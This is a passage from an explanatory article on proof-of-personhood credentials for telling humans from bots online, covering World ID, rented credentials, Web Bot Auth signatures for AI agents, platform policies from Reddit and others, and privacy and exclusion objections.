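| A payment card or phone number | No | People can get many, and fees weigh most on the poor |

Checking a document over the internet is less reliable than checking it in person because, as Adler and colleagues point out, AI tools can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence. The check also reveals the person's identity to the site, which only needed to confirm that they were human.

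World ID is the best-known biometric scheme. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how a sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID. World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and now counts about 18 million verified people, roughly 0.2% of the world's population.

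*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues against basing proof of personhood on identity, because people can lose their identity documents, have them stolen or be coerced into using them. It explores alternatives, including "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person at the same time and each leave with one anonymous token. Holding the gatherings simultaneously meets Douceur's condition that everyone takes the test at the same moment, and it prevents anyone from attending two. The main difficulty would be getting millions of people to attend regularly.

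### What the credential is worth

Suppose that 60% of humans on a site hold a credential and 1% of bots do, perhaps because their operators have rented some. Holding one is 60 times as likely for a human as for a bot. By comparison, a "human" verdict from the imaginary judge was only 2.7 times as likely for a human. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Share of bots | Any account is human | An account with a credential is human | An account without one is human |
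|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99.9% | 88% |
| 20% | 80% | 99.6% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% | 29% |
| 90% | 10% | 87% | 4% |

Even where nine in ten accounts are bots, an account with a proof-of-personhood credential is probably human. The credential is much stronger evidence than any impression from an ordinary chat.

The last column shows the share of accounts without a credential that are human. At a bot share of 20%, 80% of all accounts are human, but only 62% of those without a credential are. The 40% of humans without a credential look more suspicious, even though their behavior hasn't changed, because the other 60% have left the group while nearly all the bots have stayed in it. Once bots exceed 29% of accounts, an account without a credential is more likely to be a bot than a human.

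In the earlier trust game with hostile bots, where nobody had credentials, sending a dollar to a stranger was profitable on average until bots reached 17% of strangers. With credentials, sending it to a holder is profitable until bots reach 92%, but sending it to someone without a credential stops being profitable at 7.5%. Verified people can therefore keep dealing with each other even where most strangers are bots, but people without credentials lose strangers' trust sooner than they would if nobody had them.

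As more people get a credential, those without one are more likely to be mistaken for bots. If 95% of humans and no bots held a credential, and a fifth of accounts were bots, only 17% of the accounts without one would be human. Adler and colleagues mention a similar effect with AI agents, where people may assume that an unverified agent has something to hide. People could therefore end up needing a voluntary credential even if no site required it.

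None of this applies yet at World ID's current uptake. About one person in 500 has a credential, so not having one is almost no evidence that an account is a bot.

### Rented credentials

The 1% figure is the most important assumption in the example. If operators could get credentials for 10% of their bots, then at a bot share of 90%, only 40% of accounts with credentials would be human.

How hard it is to get bots verified depends on how many accounts each person can verify. A site with 1,000 humans and a bot share of 90% has 9,000 bots, so verifying 1% of them takes 90 rented credentials if each can verify only one account. Without a limit, one rented credential could verify all 9,000. Adler and colleagues expect that "authentication farms" would then appear, where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI.

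People have already rented out their proof of personhood. Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, verified that its members were distinct humans by making them take tests at the same time. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how hidden pools of members soon formed anyway. "Puppeteers" controlled most of these pools and at best paid people for periodically proving that they were unique. By May 2022 the project was in crisis. The tests may have worked as intended, since real people took them, but the accounts didn't act for those people.

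Idena was small, with perhaps several thousand members, and it gave them a financial reason to join. A credential that people also need for their bank or social accounts may plausibly be harder to rent, because the owner would have more to lose, but no large system has yet tested this. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that guarantees such as World ID's hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential and agents can't generate it.

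A credential also doesn't show who wrote a message. A verified person can paste in a chatbot's text or hand a dating profile to an AI agent after signing up. Adler and colleagues note that a dating app would struggle to detect this. They argue that limiting profiles per person still helps, since a romance scammer with one verified profile can reach fewer victims than one with hundreds. Under Porcelli's design, a token spent by a person's software looks exactly like one the person spent.

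### Signed identities for machines

Sites also need a way to recognise the bots they want to admit, such as search engine crawlers and AI assistants shopping for their users. These bots can identify themselves, as the disclosure laws discussed earlier require of chatbots, but sites need to be able to verify the identification.

Web Bot Auth is an attempt to standardise this. In the draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, an agent signs each request with a private cryptographic key and includes the web address where it publishes the matching public key. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone whose key appears at that address. The site can then admit, limit or block that address, as it does with other visitors.

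According to the draft, the signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise their bots, and operators who hide their bots won't sign requests. It is still a work in progress, although Cloudflare already checks such signatures, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

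Someone dealing with an agent may also want to know whether a real person is behind it. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their personhood credential to vouch for an assistant without revealing their name, and temporarily lose that ability if they fail to address harm the assistant causes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person one root credential and tying every agent to its owner, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner.

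Agents need this link to a person because nothing naturally limits their number. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that proof of personhood can't carry over directly to agents, since anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, human owners had registered an average of about 88 agents each.

Reputation fails for the same reason if agents can review one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback in a blockchain registry of AI agents. On one blockchain, Base, 770 feedback records included a purported proof of payment. The researchers flagged 92.6% of these as Sybil feedback, the same rate as for records with no evidence of dealings. The proofs were self-declared, so an operator could easily add one to a fake review.

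If delegation becomes common, the credential will become less useful for telling humans from bots, because many bots will legitimately hold one through their owners. Sites could still limit accounts and ban repeat offenders, but someone who wanted to talk to a human would need a separate label showing which accounts people run themselves.

### What platforms did in 2025 and 2026

Reddit requires only accounts that behave suspiciously to show that a human runs them, an approach that suits a place where bots are fairly rare. It may restrict accounts that fail. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the policy on 25 March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Permitted automated accounts get an "App" label, which began to appear on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

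Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the check uses Face ID or a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, and that Reddit was also considering World ID. As with X's liveness check, a pass means somebody unlocked a device, but the check doesn't stop that person from unlocking it again for another account.

Huffman said the aim was to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". But age-verification rules may require Reddit to ask for government ID in Britain, Australia and some American states, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit doesn't seem to have published how many accounts it has asked for proof, or how many failed.

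In October, Huffman went further and said that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience". McKay (2026), in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*, cites personalisation as the reason, while Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that reducing scraping and automated traffic was also a key reason. Requiring a login makes it easier to limit what each account can do, but bots can log in too.

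Digg, which had hoped to compete with Reddit, shut down shortly before Reddit's March announcement because it couldn't control the bots on its site, according to poweredbyai.app's *Reddit takes on the bots with new ‘human verification’ requirements* (2026).

Dating apps have turned to face scans, as The Tech Buzz's *Dating Apps Turn to Face Scans to Fight Bots* reports. A scan can show that a live person is present and matches the profile photos, but not who will write the messages afterwards.

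World ID for Zoom became available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026. It lets people on a video call prove that they are human and not deepfakes, and World offers to put Orbs in clients' offices. World has also launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, credentials and verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

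The early partners are weak evidence of demand. World lists Pantera Capital and Bain Capital among the partners for its Zoom product. Torpey found that Pantera and Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm, Bain Capital Crypto, had both bought World's digital currency. These firms may have good reasons to use the product, but they also gain if it succeeds.

Governments may carry out the largest deployment of proof of personhood. Every EU country has to offer its residents a free identity wallet by December 2026, and according to a European Commission paper cited by Porcelli, holding the wallet's identity data would be enough to indicate a human. Any organisation that wants to query a wallet directly will have to register under rules that apply from 24 December. In Porcelli's design, only the token issuer would have to register, so ordinary sites would not. This depends on Porcelli's reading of the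 regulation, and nobody has built the system yet.

### Objections and replies

Many people worry that a credential meant to hide their identity will expose it. Adler and colleagues reply that a site learns only that the visitor holds a valid credential, much less than it learns from a photo of a passport. This is true of the cryptography, but people leave other traces. Porcelli acknowledges that network addresses can link a person's visits, and that an issuer and a site could compare times if someone collected tokens just before using one. A government with access to the issuer's records would know who had collected tokens, though not which sites they had visited.

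Requiring a credential will also exclude some people. Refugees and others without documents may not be able to enrol, and older people may find the process difficult. Adler and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of issuer and keeping basic services open to everyone. They add that a credential could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions. Having several issuers would help. Making the credential optional would help less than it seems to, because as bots spread, others will trust people without one less even where it isn't required.

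Issuers would hold considerable power. A dishonest one could issue credentials for people who don't exist, and a hostile government could deny them to dissidents. Several independent issuers would limit the damage, since a site could stop accepting one that cheats and a person refused by one could go to another. But each additional issuer a site accepts also lets one person open more accounts, so the site has to trade protection against bad issuers for a tighter limit on accounts per person. Whoever decides which issuers are accepted would also gain some of the issuers' power.

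World ID comes with a digital currency, a financial complication that Adler and colleagues mention as a concern about such schemes in general. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World's parent company. Adler and colleagues disclose the connection and say they don't endorse World ID.

The objection about anonymity is partly about what people believe. Someone who fears that a credential could be traced to them may keep quiet, even if the mathematics makes this impossible, and few people can check it. Readers may dismiss anonymous posts by people without a credential as the work of bots, which would benefit anyone those posts criticise. Bans would also be harder to escape, even for people who broke a rule by mistake.

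Adler and colleagues answer that sites could allow each person several unlinked accounts, and that the realistic alternative may be worse. If bots overwhelm sites that have no private way to check for humans, those sites may demand full identification instead. There are already signs of this in the American states that require age checks. Porcelli cites a study that found one company serves over 60% of the age-verifying sites there and often collects face photos, government IDs and the name of the site a person wants to visit.
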